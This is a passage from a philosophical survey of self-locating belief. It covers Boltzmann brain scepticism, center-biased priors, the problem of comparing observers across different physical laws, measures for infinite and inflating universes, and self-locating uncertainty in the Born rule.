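Carroll argues in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* that theories that predict many such duplicates are "cognitively unstable", meaning that they can't be both true and justifiably believed. A Boltzmann brain's memories of physics lectures are random, so anyone who concludes from those memories that she is a Boltzmann brain undermines her own reason for thinking so. Elga compares her to someone who trusts a clock after learning that it shows random times. But the opposite belief also looks unstable. If she isn't a Boltzmann brain, her memories are reliable, and they support the theory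 that predicts the duplicates.

Elga thinks the instability is an illusion, and he explains why with a story about a pill. You swallow one from a bottle that you are fairly sure contains aspirin, then look at the label. It names a drug called Labelscramble, which makes people hallucinate random descriptions on pill bottles. If you took Labelscramble, you can't trust the label, and if you didn't, you should apparently believe it. What you should conclude depends on your prior probabilities:

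- Suppose you were certain that you would see this label only if you had taken Labelscramble. Then you took it. The label is evidence because it was likelier to appear if you had taken the drug, and this doesn't require you to be a reliable reader.
- Suppose you also took seriously many other explanations, such as a different drug, a mislabeled bottle or failing eyes, and each was about equally likely to produce this label. You should be confident that something is wrong but unsure what.
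- Suppose Labelscramble makes people see 100 random characters, while mislabeled bottles always carry the label of a real drug. A readable label is then strong evidence that you did not take Labelscramble.

In each version, your credences settle at definite values. Elga applies the same method to Boltzmann brains, using a point he credits to the physicist Don Page and to Dogramaci and Schoenfield's *Why I Am Not a Boltzmann Brain* (2025). Boltzmann brains may have a far wider range of experiences than humans do, much as random strings vary more than drug labels. Any particular human experience would then be far more probable for a human in a small universe without Boltzmann brains than for a Boltzmann brain in a large one. Under center indifference, you should conclude that the universe is small, even though your cosmological evidence seems to show that it is large.

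Even if the evidence for a large universe were strong enough to outweigh this, you would still have to weigh the hypothesis that you are a Boltzmann brain against the hypotheses that you are insane, a brain in a vat or the victim of an elaborate conspiracy, and perhaps none of them would get much credence. If you reject center indifference, you can accept the large universe and remain confident that you are human. Elga doesn't say whether you should reject center indifference.

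### Brains or No Brains?

Dorr and Arntzenius compare two theories that agree about ordinary observers. According to Brains, fluctuations after the heat death of the universe produce a finite but enormous number of Boltzmann brains, whose lives add up to far more time than the lives of all ordinary observers. According to No Brains, some mechanism prevents this. An experience of drinking tea at a keyboard takes up a much smaller share of observer-time if Brains is true, so under their rule PROPORTION, having that experience strongly favors No Brains. This would be true even if no Boltzmann brain ever had your evidence, because the many brains with experiences nothing like yours would still reduce that share.

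To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that on both theories, ordinary observers live for 1,000 units of time in total and have your evidence during one of them. On Brains, Boltzmann brains live for another trillion units and have your evidence during 1,000 of them. The share of observer-time with your evidence is 1/1,000 on No Brains and about one in a billion on Brains, so your evidence favors No Brains by a factor of about a million. But if Brains is true, 1,000 of the 1,001 units with your evidence belong to Boltzmann brains, so you are almost certainly a Boltzmann brain.

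No Brains might deserve a lower prior probability, for instance if its mechanism is an arbitrary addition to the theory. Dorr and Arntzenius accept this but think a large enough difference becomes harder to justify as the number of Boltzmann brains grows. If No Brains started out a million times less probable, the two theories would end up equally probable. Your credence would then be about 1/2 that you are a Boltzmann brain and about 1 in 2,000 that you are an ordinary person in a universe with Boltzmann brains.

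These figures assume self-sampling, as Elga says his model implicitly does. Self-indication compares the total amounts of time with your evidence, not the shares, so it favors Brains by 1,001 to 1. From equal priors, your credence that you are a Boltzmann brain would be 1,000/1,002. It is therefore much harder for someone who uses self-indication to avoid the problem by doubting the theory.

Redefining "observer" doesn't help much either. Dorr and Arntzenius say they would get almost the same results if they counted only creatures with complete bodies, or only those that live long enough to develop certain mental abilities. Among the creatures that qualify, those produced by late fluctuations would still have far more total observer-time.

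### The xerographic distribution

Another option is to accept the theory and assume that you are not typical of the beings who share your evidence. Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, developed a formal version of this. Suppose a theory T predicts N copies of all the data that humanity has. Even if T specifies what each copy will see next, it doesn't specify which copy is us. Srednicki and Hartle therefore add a list of probabilities, one for each copy, which they call the xerographic distribution. If ξ(i) is the probability that we are copy i, the probability that we will next see a result q is

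P(q given T and ξ) = sum over all copies i of ξ(i) × P(copy i sees q given T).

Observations test T and ξ together. Srednicki and Hartle call the pair a framework and give it a prior equal to the prior for T times the prior for ξ.

In a later talk, *The Xerographic Distribution*, Srednicki and Hartle (2010) apply this to a theory with one ordinary copy of our data and a large number of Boltzmann copies. The ordinary copy's future continues its past, but the Boltzmann copies' futures are wildly different. Suppose there are 999 Boltzmann copies. The probability that the next few seconds will go as expected is 1/1,000 if all copies have equal weight, and 1 if the ordinary copy has all the weight. When those seconds pass and nothing strange happens, the odds shift by a factor of 1,000 toward the second framework. Srednicki and Hartle call the zero weight for Boltzmann brains a "working assumption"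 and say that all of science implicitly relies on it.

The wait counts against the combination of this theory and equal weights, but someone committed to equal weights can keep them and reject the theory. The test also depends on your memory of the last few seconds. In a large enough universe, many Boltzmann brains falsely remember waiting and seeing nothing strange, so anyone who doubted her memories before the test has the same reason to doubt them afterward.

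The freedom to choose weights can also make a theory too easy to protect. In a model that Srednicki and Hartle use, a universe goes through a series of cycles, each either red or blue, and we observe red. Suppose there are ten cycles with one observer in each. On one theory all ten are red, and on the other only two are. Seeing red favors the all-red theory by 5 to 1 if we are equally likely to be any observer, but favors neither theory if we are equally likely to be any observer who sees red. But if we take the theory with two red cycles for granted, our data favor the second of these assumptions over the first by 5 to 1, because the second guarantees that we see red. Srednicki and Hartle acknowledge that this assumption explains the data "trivially". The assumption that we are not Boltzmann brains is less trivial, because it predicts something about what we will see next.

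Srednicki and Hartle do not always choose the weights freely. When many laboratories across a large universe measure the same constant, they give every copy of the experiment equal weight, because no physical difference between the copies gives a reason to favor one. Boltzmann brains do differ physically from ordinary observers, but they justify giving Boltzmann brains less weight on the grounds that doing so is useful for prediction.

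### A discount factor

Dogramaci and colleagues look for a reason to build such a preference into the ur-prior. Two of them, Dogramaci and Schoenfield, had argued earlier that evidence for a multitude of Boltzmann duplicates does not confirm that you are one. In the draft, they accept that two of their earlier arguments against center indifference rest on questionable assumptions, and that a third yields only the skeptical result everyone expected. They start instead from common replies to Descartes's demon, an imagined being who makes all your experiences misleading. Some philosophers say that you may trust your own experience because you could not inquire into anything otherwise, or because nobody can really believe that she is massively deceived. These replies don't explain why you should trust other people's experiences. Yet under center indifference, you can be confident that you aren't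 deceived only if you are confident that most people with ordinary evidence aren't.

The alternative is called center bias. Within any world, an undeceived center has a higher ur-prior probability than a deceived one, while two deceived centers, or two undeceived ones, have equal probability. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets the size of the gap. If the factor is 0.1, a deceived center gets a tenth of the probability of an undeceived one in the same world.

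There are two main versions. Self-indication with bias keeps each undeceived center's usual share under self-indication, multiplies each deceived center's share by the discount factor, and assigns the remaining probability to the null center. Self-sampling with bias keeps the same ratio between deceived and undeceived centers' shares but scales them all up until they add up to the world's whole probability.

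In the invented example of Brains and No Brains, a factor of 0.1 would raise your probability of being ordinary, if Brains is true, only from 1/1,001 to 1/101. A factor of 1/100,000 would raise it to 99 percent. No fixed factor is small enough for every theory, since another theory can always contain more duplicates. The table shows what the smaller factor does under each rule:

| Rule | Effect of your evidence on the odds | Probability that you are ordinary, given Brains |
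|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling, no discount | about a million to 1 for No Brains | 1/1,001 |
| Self-sampling, discount on your duplicates only | about a billion to 1 for No Brains | 99% |
| Self-sampling, discount on all Boltzmann brains | about 10,000 to 1 for No Brains | 99% |
| Self-indication, no discount | 1,001 to 1 for Brains | 1/1,001 |
| Self-indication, either discount | about even | 99% |

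The second row matters because Dogramaci and colleagues are not sure that every Boltzmann brain is deceived. One that feels a headache, perceives no surroundings and thinks it is a Boltzmann brain may not be wrong about anything. If the discount applies only to your duplicates, self-sampling counts even more heavily against Brains than without a discount, because the other Boltzmann brains still take up nearly all the observer-time. In this example, the self-indication version lets you accept Brains on ordinary scientific grounds while believing that you are human. The self-sampling version would need a discount of around one in a billion on all Boltzmann brains to come close to that result.

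### A fair coin and a green light

The choice between the two versions also affects credences about coins. In a case from Dogramaci and colleagues, an undeceived person spends Monday in a green room and dies that night. Someone then tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a deceived person comes into existence on Tuesday in a white room bathed in green light. If it lands tails, an undeceived person comes into existence on Tuesday in a green room. Nobody else ever exists. With a discount factor of 0.1, the ur-priors are:

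| | Monday, heads | Tuesday, heads (deceived) | Monday, tails | Tuesday, tails | Null center, heads | Credence in heads, given Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-indication with bias | 1/4 | 1/40 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 9/40 | 1/2 |
| Self-sampling with bias | 20/44 | 2/44 | 11/44 | 11/44 | 0 | 20/31 |

Under self-sampling, the deceived person's lost probability goes to the person on Monday in the heads world. Someone who knows it is Monday is therefore 65 percent confident that a fair coin will land heads, although nobody has tossed it yet. Under self-indication, the lost probability goes to the null center, so her credence stays at 50 percent.

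Self-indication has a different problem here. The probability that you exist is 11/20 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails, so your existence is evidence for tails, even though two people live for a day each either way. You could remove the null center by conditioning the ur-prior on "I exist", but the prior for heads would then be 11/31 instead of 1/2. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow suggested to Dogramaci and colleagues that a coin toss should not affect the probability that you exist if it makes no difference to who exists or for how long. Dogramaci and colleagues prove that no prior can satisfy this principle, match the chances of future coin tosses and also favor undeceived centers.

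### Opening your eyes

All of this assumes that we know which centers are deceived, but Dogramaci and colleagues find it hard to define what makes a center deceived. Suppose you are blindfolded in a room that you know has white walls, and you press a button that turns on a red light. When you take off the blindfold, the wall looks red, as you expected. If a center is deceived whenever appearance and reality differ, the discount applies to people in your situation, and a strong enough discount would make you confident that the wall really is red.

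It might be better to define people as deceived when the credences that are rational on their evidence are badly wrong. But this definition is circular, because center bias is supposed to determine which credences are rational. We could avoid the circularity by measuring how wrong people would be if they followed center indifference. However, someone with our evidence who followed it would be unsure about the external world, so her credences would not be very inaccurate even if she were a Boltzmann brain. The discount would then hardly apply to the beings it was meant for.

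Even if the definition is clear, center bias can make you change your mind predictably. Suppose your eyes are closed and you know you will see a red wall when you open them. You think there is a 1 percent chance that the color is due to trick lighting. With your eyes closed, you are not deceived in either case. Once you open them, you are deceived if the lighting is a trick, so the discount factor of 0.1 cuts the odds of trick lighting to a tenth of what they were. Your credence in it falls to about 0.1 percent, even though you saw what you knew you would see.

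This violates Reflection, the principle that your credence now should equal your expected future rational credence. Thirders in the Sleeping Beauty problem also violate it, since Beauty knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will fall from 1/2 to 1/3. But her case involves erasing memories, or creating a duplicate with false ones, while here your memory is working normally.

If you can choose whether to open your eyes, you can raise your confidence that the lighting is normal just by opening them. Sometimes it is fine for a choice to change your beliefs in a predictable way. For example, a donkey that wonders whether it is the kind that goes left can find out by going left, because the answer is not independent of its choice. But the lighting in the room is independent of your decision to open your eyes, and you know this beforehand.

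### Discounting whole lives

Dogramaci and colleagues consider a fix that applies the discount to agents instead of centers. If someone is deceived at any point in her life, every center in her life gets the same discount. In the trick-lighting case, the discount applies both before and after you open your eyes, so opening them no longer changes your credence.

But this repair conflicts with chance. Harry and Sally wake with their eyes closed and with the same evidence. A fair coin toss will decide whether both die in a moment or both live. If they live, Harry will hallucinate a red room and Sally will see a real one. Harry's early center therefore gets a discount in the world where they live but not in the world where they die. With a factor of 0.1 and self-indication, the two early centers have weights of 1 and 1 if they die, and 0.1 and 1 if they live. Their credence that they are about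 to die is

2 / (2 + 1.1) = 20/31,

or about 65 percent, instead of the 50 percent that a fair coin warrants.

The conflict arises even without self-indication. Suppose Sally lives only on Monday and Harry only on Tuesday, for the same length of time. On Tuesday afternoon, a fair coin decides whether Harry's evening experience of a red room will be accurate. To match the coin's chances, Sally's centers and Harry's morning center must each have the same probability whichever way the coin lands. But Harry's morning center has the same probability as each of Sally's if his evening experience is accurate, because nobody is deceived, and less if it is inaccurate, because his whole life is discounted. No prior can meet all these conditions.

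Returning to centers doesn't avoid every problem of this kind. Eve knows that she has a 0.000001 percent chance of suddenly vaporizing. In the world where she is about to vaporize, she expects to go on living. If that counts as being deceived, the discount applies to her there, and she will be less confident that she will vaporize than the chance warrants.

Dogramaci and colleagues leave open whether someone could define deception so that it covers Boltzmann brains and brains in vats but not Harry, Eve or a person fooled by a lamp, but they offer no such definition. One physical rule they mention gives much more probability to centers in the early universe than to later ones. That would make you unlikely to be a Boltzmann brain, and it would not affect the trick-lighting case if everyone in it lives in the same era. But they call the rule brute force and don't recommend it. The arguments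 for trusting your own experience give no reason to favor one era over another.

They also restrict themselves to finitely many worlds with finitely many centers in each. In an infinite universe, the proportion of Boltzmann brains depends on a cosmological measure, a rule for assigning proportions to infinite populations. Dorr and Arntzenius point out that some simple measures give nearly all the weight to Boltzmann brains, or to "Boltzmann babies" that form soon after a big bang and roast to death. They recommend a weighted average of simple measures, which doesn't require a definition of deception. Suppose a theory allows two measures with equal weight, and one of them makes your evidence almost impossible. Including that measure reduces the theory's probability for the evidence by only about half, compared with using the other measure alone. After you condition on the evidence, nearly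 all the weight goes to the other measure.

This averaging doesn't help in a finite universe, because all the limiting procedures that Dorr and Arntzenius consider agree with PROPORTION there. If Boltzmann brains had most of the observer-time with your evidence in such a universe, you would again have to doubt the theory or your own experience.

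## Comparing observers who live under different laws of physics

"Different laws of physics" can mean two things. In some cosmological theories, a single spacetime contains regions with different constants of nature, because the same fundamental laws allow space to settle into different states. Observers in different regions would discover different effective laws, and the question of which region you live in is about where you are within one world. Alternatively, the fundamental laws themselves might have been different. Two different sets of fundamental laws belong to two separate possible worlds, at most one of which is actual.

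Suppose that 10 observers live under laws A and 1,000 under laws B, and you don't know which you live under. If A and B hold in two regions of one world, center indifference gives you a credence of about 99 percent (1,000/1,010) that you live under B. If they hold in separate possible worlds, each with a prior probability of 1/2, self-indication still gives about 99 percent, but self-sampling gives 50 percent. Gunter (2019) points out in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* that the two rules would agree if every possible world were actual, since all observers would then belong to one world.

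Gunter applies this to the physicist Max Tegmark's claim that life is absent or very sparse unless a universe has three dimensions of space and one of time (or the reverse). The claim seems to explain why we find ourselves in a universe with those dimensions, but it doesn't help a self-sampler who believes in only one universe. Such a self-sampler divides the same total probability among a universe's observers whether there are few or many. They could still ask whether the few observers in a sparsely populated universe would have experiences like ours, but that argument doesn't depend on the number of observers.

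### Choosing a clock

Dorr and Arntzenius's rule PROPORTION divides a world's probability according to observer-time, so you need a way to measure time. Suppose a world has two inhabitants. One lives for 100 years, and the other lives for one year but thinks 1,000 times as fast. The fast thinker has about 1 percent of the observer-time if you measure clock time (1 of 101 years), but about 91 percent if you measure subjective time (1,000 of 1,100 subjective years).

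Dorr's example of the undetectable field that speeds up everything in a room favors subjective time. But in that example the same person's thoughts speed up, so we know what counts as the same amount of thinking. Two beings with different kinds of brain may have no such common standard. Measuring by the complexity of physical changes, the other unit that Dorr and Arntzenius mention, can give a third answer. If the slow thinker's brain has 100 times as many parts changing at once, counting all those changes gives it 10,000 units to the fast thinker's 1,000. The fast thinker's share drops to 1/11.

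Within one spacetime, relativity assigns a proper time to every observer's path, even in regions with unfamiliar effective laws. Proper time is the time that a clock carried along the path would show. But nobody can carry a clock to a world with a separate spacetime, and the physical processes that define our units may not exist there. For example, we define the second by the radiation of cesium atoms, and a world with other laws may contain no atoms.

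The choice of time unit matters more for self-indication than for self-sampling. PROPORTION uses only ratios within a world, so measuring one world's time in smaller units leaves its inhabitants' shares the same. Self-indication compares totals across worlds. Suppose two worlds have one observer each, and each observer lives for 100 ticks of the fastest process in their own world. If a tick in the first world counts for as much as ten ticks in the second, self-indication favors the first by 10 to 1, but nothing in either set of laws determines how much a tick in one world counts relative to a tick in the other. Counting whole lives avoids the problem, but then a creature that lives for a day counts as much as one that lives for a million years.

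### Spreading the prior over places

You could try to avoid these choices by starting with places instead of observers. One proposal gives every location in a world an equal share of the world's probability, whether or not anyone lives there:

P(world, location) = P(world) / number of locations.

You then condition on what you know about your own location. This rules out locations that contain only rock or empty space, so you don't have to define "observer" beforehand. Suppose two equally probable worlds have a million locations each, and your evidence fits one location in the first and 1,000 in the second. The odds become 1,000 to 1 in favor of the second world, as they would under self-indication.

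But this result depends on both worlds having the same number of locations. If the second world has a billion locations, the share that fits your evidence is 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million. This is the same as the first world's share, so the odds are even. The rule therefore favors worlds where beings like you occupy a larger share of the locations, rather than worlds with more of them.

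For worlds with the same laws, you might be able to choose one set of locations large enough for all of them. Worlds with different laws may have no locations that correspond. One may have a continuous space with infinitely many points, another a finite number of cells, and a third no space at all. Even in a world made of cells, you would have to decide how to count. If you mark one cell for each observer, dividing every cell into ten reduces the observers' share of the cells to a tenth of what it was. If you count every cell that an observer's body fills, the division makes no difference, but larger bodies get larger shares.

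Gunter recommends comparing densities of observers, partly because a density can be finite when the number of observers is infinite. This requires a measure of volume that works across universes. Gunter imagines two universes that are identical except that all the electrons, protons and other structures in one are supposedly half the size. We have no reason to think any fact about length distinguishes them, so a good measure shouldn't make the supposedly smaller one denser. The measure also has to handle universes with different numbers of dimensions. A region with finite area has zero volume in three dimensions, so the ordinary measure would make any inhabited two-dimensional universe infinitely denser than ours. If life is possible in two dimensions, it would then be surprising that we live in three.

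Gunter suggests measuring a region by how much information it can hold. Suppose one universe is an endless tape of cells, each containing 0 or 1, and another is a two-dimensional grid of the same cells. The tape's measure gives each cell a volume of 2, and the grid's measure gives each cell a volume of 1. Since every cell holds one bit, we rescale the grid's measure so that its cells also have a volume of 2. We can then compare the two universes even though they have different numbers of dimensions.

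This works only if a finite region holds a finite amount of information, but specifying the exact position of a point particle on a meter-long rod generally takes infinitely many digits. Gunter considers measuring how quickly cruder descriptions of a universe approach its real behavior, but this requires a standard for what makes a description good enough. Judging descriptions by how well they preserve observers' experiences would make an empty description perfect for a universe without observers. Observers under different laws could also be compared by the length of the shortest description of their experience, which doesn't require a measure of volume.

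### Populations with no upper limit

Self-indication has a further problem when populations have no upper limit, because its usual formula divides by the largest population under consideration. You could instead multiply each world's prior probability by its population and rescale the results to add up to 1, but that works only if their sum is finite.

Suppose your prior probability that there are exactly n observers is proportional to 1/n². This is a valid prior, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... adds up to about 1.64. It gives a population above a trillion less than one chance in a trillion. Multiplying each term by n gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit, so these terms can't be rescaled into probabilities.

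You could impose a maximum population, but your conclusions would depend on the maximum you chose. With a maximum of 10²⁴, there is about a 50 percent chance that your world has at most a trillion observers. With a maximum of 10¹⁰⁰, the chance is about 12 percent, and with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ it is about 1 percent. Gunter sets the maximum at e¹⁸⁹, or roughly 10⁸², which is an upper bound on the number of atoms in the observable universe. The chance of at most e²³ observers, about 10 billion, is about 23/189, or 12 percent. Gunter concludes that self-indication doesn't make the small population we see absurdly unlikely.

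That maximum comes from our own physics, though, and may not apply in worlds with different laws. A prior proportional to 1/n³ would solve the problem without a maximum, because multiplying it by n gives the terms 1/n², which have a finite sum. In general, the expected population has to be finite. This is hard to combine with a preference for simple theories, since a very short description can specify an enormous number, such as 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. Under a prior that falls as fast as 1/n³, a theory with that population would have almost no probability, however simple its laws were. Weighting worlds by density avoids the divergence if density has an upper limit, but it requires the common measure of volume.

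### An infinite chessboard

Infinite populations also cause problems within a single world. Bostrom (2002) pointed out in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* that even the standard Big Bang theory implies an infinite world if space is open or flat. Dogramaci and colleagues note that someone could use infinity to resist the skeptical argument about Boltzmann brains. If a universe contains infinitely many ordinary copies of you and infinitely many Boltzmann copies, it isn't obvious that center indifference makes you more likely to be one than the other.

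Dorr and Arntzenius start with an easy case called Chessboard. Black and white houses cover an infinite plane in a chessboard pattern. One person is born in each house at the same time and spends 20 years locked inside, unable to see its color. The doors then open, and everyone dies 60 years later. While you are still inside, your credence that your house is black should be 1/2. Some people object that infinity divided by infinity has no value, so the proportion of people in black houses does not exist. Dorr and Arntzenius agree that it does not exist, but see no reason why it should be the only basis for your credence.

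Their replacement, LIMITING PROPORTION, uses a series of ever larger spheres (circles, on a plane) with the same center. For each sphere, you calculate the share of observer-time inside it that has some property. If the shares approach the same number wherever you put the center, that number should be your prior for having the property. The principle applies only if every finite region contains finitely many observers with finite lives, and if there is a limit to how far they travel. On the chessboard, any imbalance between black and white comes from houses near the edge of the circle. These make up a shrinking share of the total as the circle grows, so the share of black houses approaches 1/2.

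You could get a different answer by listing the houses in a different order. If you always take two white houses after each black one, you never run out of either color, and a third of the houses on your list are black. Dorr and Arntzenius reply that keeping the proportion at 1/3 requires ever larger jumps between houses on the list, and that simplicity is a legitimate reason to prefer the spheres. A critic could define distance differently so that these jumps count as short. Dorr and Arntzenius answer that physics uses the real distances, not the invented ones.

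A more serious objection starts from a principle they call permutation-invariance. Suppose a relation R links every observer to exactly one observer, and exactly one observer is linked to each. The principle requires your prior for having a property to equal your prior for being linked to someone who has it. This seems to capture the idea that all observers count equally. But suppose you arrange everyone on the chessboard in an endless line where every third person lives in a black house, and R links each person to the next. You must then give the same probability to three claims:

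- You live in a black house.
- The next person does.
- The person after that does.

Exactly one of these is true, so each has a probability of 1/3. Other arrangements give every other fraction between 0 and 1. You can meet all these requirements only by giving zero prior probability either to Chessboard or to being an observer in it. The same reasoning applies to other infinite worlds, so you would have to be certain that the number of observers is finite. Dorr and Arntzenius consider this a decisive reason to reject permutation-invariance.

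That seems right, because nobody should be certain of this before looking at the sky. But it changes what justifies the equal shares. In a finite world, center indifference still holds when we swap observers without regard to where they live. On the chessboard, the answer of 1/2 depends on the distances between houses, and therefore on the geometry that the world's laws provide.

### When simple methods disagree

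Even an ordinary geometry may not determine which probabilities to assign. In Uneven Road, an infinite road is divided by a wall, with houses 100 meters apart to the west and 10 kilometers apart to the east. Any long stretch of road centered on the wall has 100 houses in the west for each one in the east, so LIMITING PROPORTION gives you a probability of 100/101 of living in the west. If you instead count outward from the wall, adding one house on each side at every step, you get 1/2. Dorr and Arntzenius think both methods are fairly simple and recommend averaging them. With equal weights, your probability of living in the west is about 75 percent. Your chance of living in the east is then about 25 percent, compared with less than 1 percent under LIMITING PROPORTION alone, so finding yourself there counts only mildly against the theory that the road is like this.

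Both methods give zero probability to your living in the nth house from the wall, for every n, although you are certain to live in one of the houses. This violates countable additivity, which leads to the problems that Weatherson described. Dorr and Arntzenius say that they don't require countable additivity.

In another of their examples, The Cliff, distance itself is a poor guide. Black, gray and white houses fill an infinite half-plane that ends at a cliff, and the houses and their inhabitants get smaller and more crowded toward the edge. A gray house stands halfway between each black house and the cliff, and a white house halfway between each gray house and the cliff, so every line of houses running toward the cliff has one of each color. This suggests a probability of 1/3 for living in a black house. But along any line parallel to the cliff, black houses are twice as common as gray ones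 and gray ones twice as common as white ones, which suggests 4/7. Dorr and Arntzenius again prefer to average the two answers. By changing the details, they can push one method's answer close to 0 and the other's close to 1, so choosing one method would mean dogmatically treating the color of your house as overwhelming evidence.

In some geometries, nested spheres don't give a single answer, because the limiting share depends on where the spheres are centered. One example is a world of rooms, each connected to three others in a pattern that branches forever and never loops back. Each room holds one observer, and the distance between two rooms is the number of doors between them. The rooms on one side of a chosen door are black, and those on the other side are white. If you count outward from the black room next to that door, the share of white rooms approaches 1/3. It approaches 2/3 if you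 start from the white room next to the door, and 1/6 if you start one room deeper in the black half.

Gunter argues that the starting point doesn't matter because two large enough balls around different centers overlap almost completely. That is true in flat space, where the edge becomes a negligible part of the whole, but not in the branching world, where about half of the rooms are always in the outermost layer. Even in flat space, the density may not approach a limit. Gunter describes a universe of alternating populated and empty rings, each with the same area as everything inside it. As the ball grows, the density keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

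### Measures for an inflating universe

The spacetime of modern cosmology has no useful spheres of this kind either. In relativity, the closest four-dimensional equivalent of a sphere is bounded by hyperboloids and generally contains infinitely many observers, so we can't calculate a share inside it.

Eternal inflation makes this problem pressing. In this theory, most of space keeps expanding at an enormous rate while pockets of ordinary space keep forming within it. In the most plausible models, the pockets come in many kinds with different physical conditions, and only a few kinds can support life. There are still infinitely many pockets with life, and most of them contain infinitely many observers. Your prior for living under a given set of effective laws therefore depends on how you take the limit when counting observers.

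Dorr and Arntzenius describe several cosmological measures, the rules that assign proportions to infinite populations:

- **Proper time:** start from a finite slice of space, follow freely moving paths into the future for the same amount of time on each path's clock, calculate the shares in the region covered, and then extend the time.
- **Scale factor:** do the same, but follow each path until the space around it has expanded by a fixed factor.
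- **Causal diamond:** choose a single path and count only what could both receive a signal from an early point on it and send one to a late point.
- **Pocket-based:** calculate shares separately for each type of pocket, then use another rule to weight the types.

The proper time measure gives bizarre results because new pockets form so quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of pockets grows tenfold every billion years. Wherever you cut off the count, about ten times as many pockets will have reached an age of 13 billion years as 14 billion. If life is equally common at both ages, there are about ten times as many observers at 13 billion years. At the real rate, nearly all observers live extremely soon after their local Big Bang, and an observer is very unlikely to measure our background temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

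Some versions of the pocket-based measure have the opposite problem. If you follow part of a pocket like ours forever, you find a finite number of ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains.

Dorr and Arntzenius compare this to The Cliff, where the answer depends on the direction in which you count. They recommend the same treatment, which they call COMPROMISE. For a sufficiently detailed hypothesis H,

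Pr(I am F given H) = sum over simple measures of (weight × expected share of F on that measure, given H).

The weights add up to 1, and simpler measures generally get more weight. Conditioning on your evidence removes nearly all the weight from measures that make that evidence extremely improbable, so Dorr and Arntzenius don't think the choice of measure is a crisis for inflation. They would count the choice of measure against a theory only if every simple measure that gives the theory substantial probability made your evidence extremely improbable.

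Others draw stronger conclusions. The physicist Paul Steinhardt argues that a theory that needs an added measure makes no firm predictions. Tegmark thinks the problem shows that space and time are not really infinite. He has also written as if nature "subscribes to" one correct measure that we have to discover. If so, a measure could be part of a world's laws, and we would need only a prior over laws. Dorr and Arntzenius find such facts about measures obscure and unnecessary. If you take a prior that includes them and delete every claim about which measure is correct, your probabilities for everything else stay the same and still form a weighted average of simple measures.

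COMPROMISE averages within each world, which is an advantage when worlds have different fundamental laws. The measure for an inflating space can use clocks and light signals, and the measure for a grid of cells can use steps between cells, so no single measure has to cover both. This suits self-sampling, which needs only shares of observers within a world. Someone who accepts self-indication still has to compare two infinite totals that have no common unit. Everyone also needs a way to judge simplicity that isn't biased toward one set of laws, and Dorr and Arntzenius doubt there is a single correct way to measure it.

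### The Born rule in a large universe

*The Born Rule Dies* (Page 2009) argues that the Born rule, which gives the probabilities in quantum mechanics, is insufficient if the universe contains distant copies of your laboratory. A quantum state gives each possible result of a measurement an amplitude, and the rule says that the result's probability is the square of the amplitude's size. Formally, the rule uses projection operators, which represent yes-or-no questions about a definite system. You don't know which of the laboratories is yours, so you don't know which operator to use to predict the result of your own experiment.

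Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, illustrate the problem with two systems, A and B, which can each be in state 1 or state 2. The quantum state determines the probability of finding A in state 1, and likewise for B. But no projection operator represents the question of whether the system in front of you is in state 1 when it might be either. To answer it, you need two extra weights, p(A) and p(B):

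P(1) = p(A) × P(A is in state 1) + p(B) × P(B is in state 1).

If the probabilities for A and B are 0.9 and 0.2, equal weights give 0.55, while weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.76. The quantum state doesn't determine the weights, even if you know it perfectly.

Page restated the argument in *Born's Rule Is Insufficient in a Large Universe* (2010). Joshua Cooperman replied in *Rescuing the Born Rule for Quantum Cosmology* (2010) that Page defines the Born rule too narrowly, and that it yields all the probabilities Page wants if we allow generalized measurements. Albrecht and Phillips object that Cooperman has to introduce the equivalent of p(A) and p(B) himself. Their objection is reasonable, since a generalized measurement can combine the questions about A and B in any proportion. Page also accepts operators that aren't projections, so he and Cooperman disagree more about what to call the Born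 rule than about the physics.

Page's approach assigns an "awareness operator" to each possible observation and uses it to calculate the observation's probability. In *Possibilities for Probabilities* (2017), he says the main open question is what these operators are. In effect, his approach makes the prior over observers part of the laws of physics but leaves that prior unspecified.

Albrecht and Phillips would leave out the extra weights. They argue that all the probabilities we use successfully have a quantum origin, even when we don't notice it. For a coin toss, they estimate that random molecular motion makes the timing of nerve signals uncertain by about a millisecond, which is enough to change the coin's rotation by half a turn. Since p(A) and p(B) have no such origin, they conclude that we should not use a theory to answer questions that depend on them. When Carroll suggested a bet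 on the millionth digit of pi as a counterexample, they replied that the randomness comes from how people choose which digit to bet on. But someone who has never calculated that digit could reasonably give each value a probability of 1/10 however the bet came about. Their policy also has a serious drawback in a universe with many copies of us, because the unanswered questions include what our next experiment will show.

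### Weighting observers by squared amplitude

*Many Worlds, the Born Rule, and Self-Locating Uncertainty* (Carroll and Sebens, 2013) tries to derive the weights instead. It assumes the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result of a measurement happens on some branch of the quantum state. The branches count here as parts of a single world because they belong to one quantum universe. They separate in far less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while human perception takes at least tens of milliseconds. So for a moment, copies of you on different branches haven't yet seen the result, and each could know the whole quantum state without knowing which copy they are.

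Giving every branch equal credence would contradict experiments. If the squared amplitudes of "up" and "down" are 1/3 and 2/3, we see "down" about twice as often, though there may be only one branch of each kind. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Sebens and Carroll, 2015) describes another problem. Alice measures a particle with equal squared amplitudes for up and down, but doesn't look at the result. If it is up, Bob's device then measures a second particle, which splits that branch in two. Counting branches would raise Alice's credence in up from 1/2 to 2/3 just because Bob's device measured a different particle.

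Their alternative is the Epistemic Separability Principle. Roughly, the probability you assign to a result in your laboratory shouldn't depend on what happens to the rest of the universe. To apply it to branches with equal amplitudes, they imagine two detectors that respond to the same particle. One branch shows a heart on the first detector and a club on the second, and the other shows a diamond and a spade. They then rewire the second detector so that the heart goes with the spade and the diamond with the club. This shouldn't affect the probability of a heart on the first detector, so the original heart branch is as probable as the new heart-and-spade branch. Rewiring the first detector instead would have produced the same pairings, so the probability of a spade on the second shouldn't change either. The original spade branch is therefore also as probable as the new heart-and-spade branch,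 which makes the two original branches equally probable.

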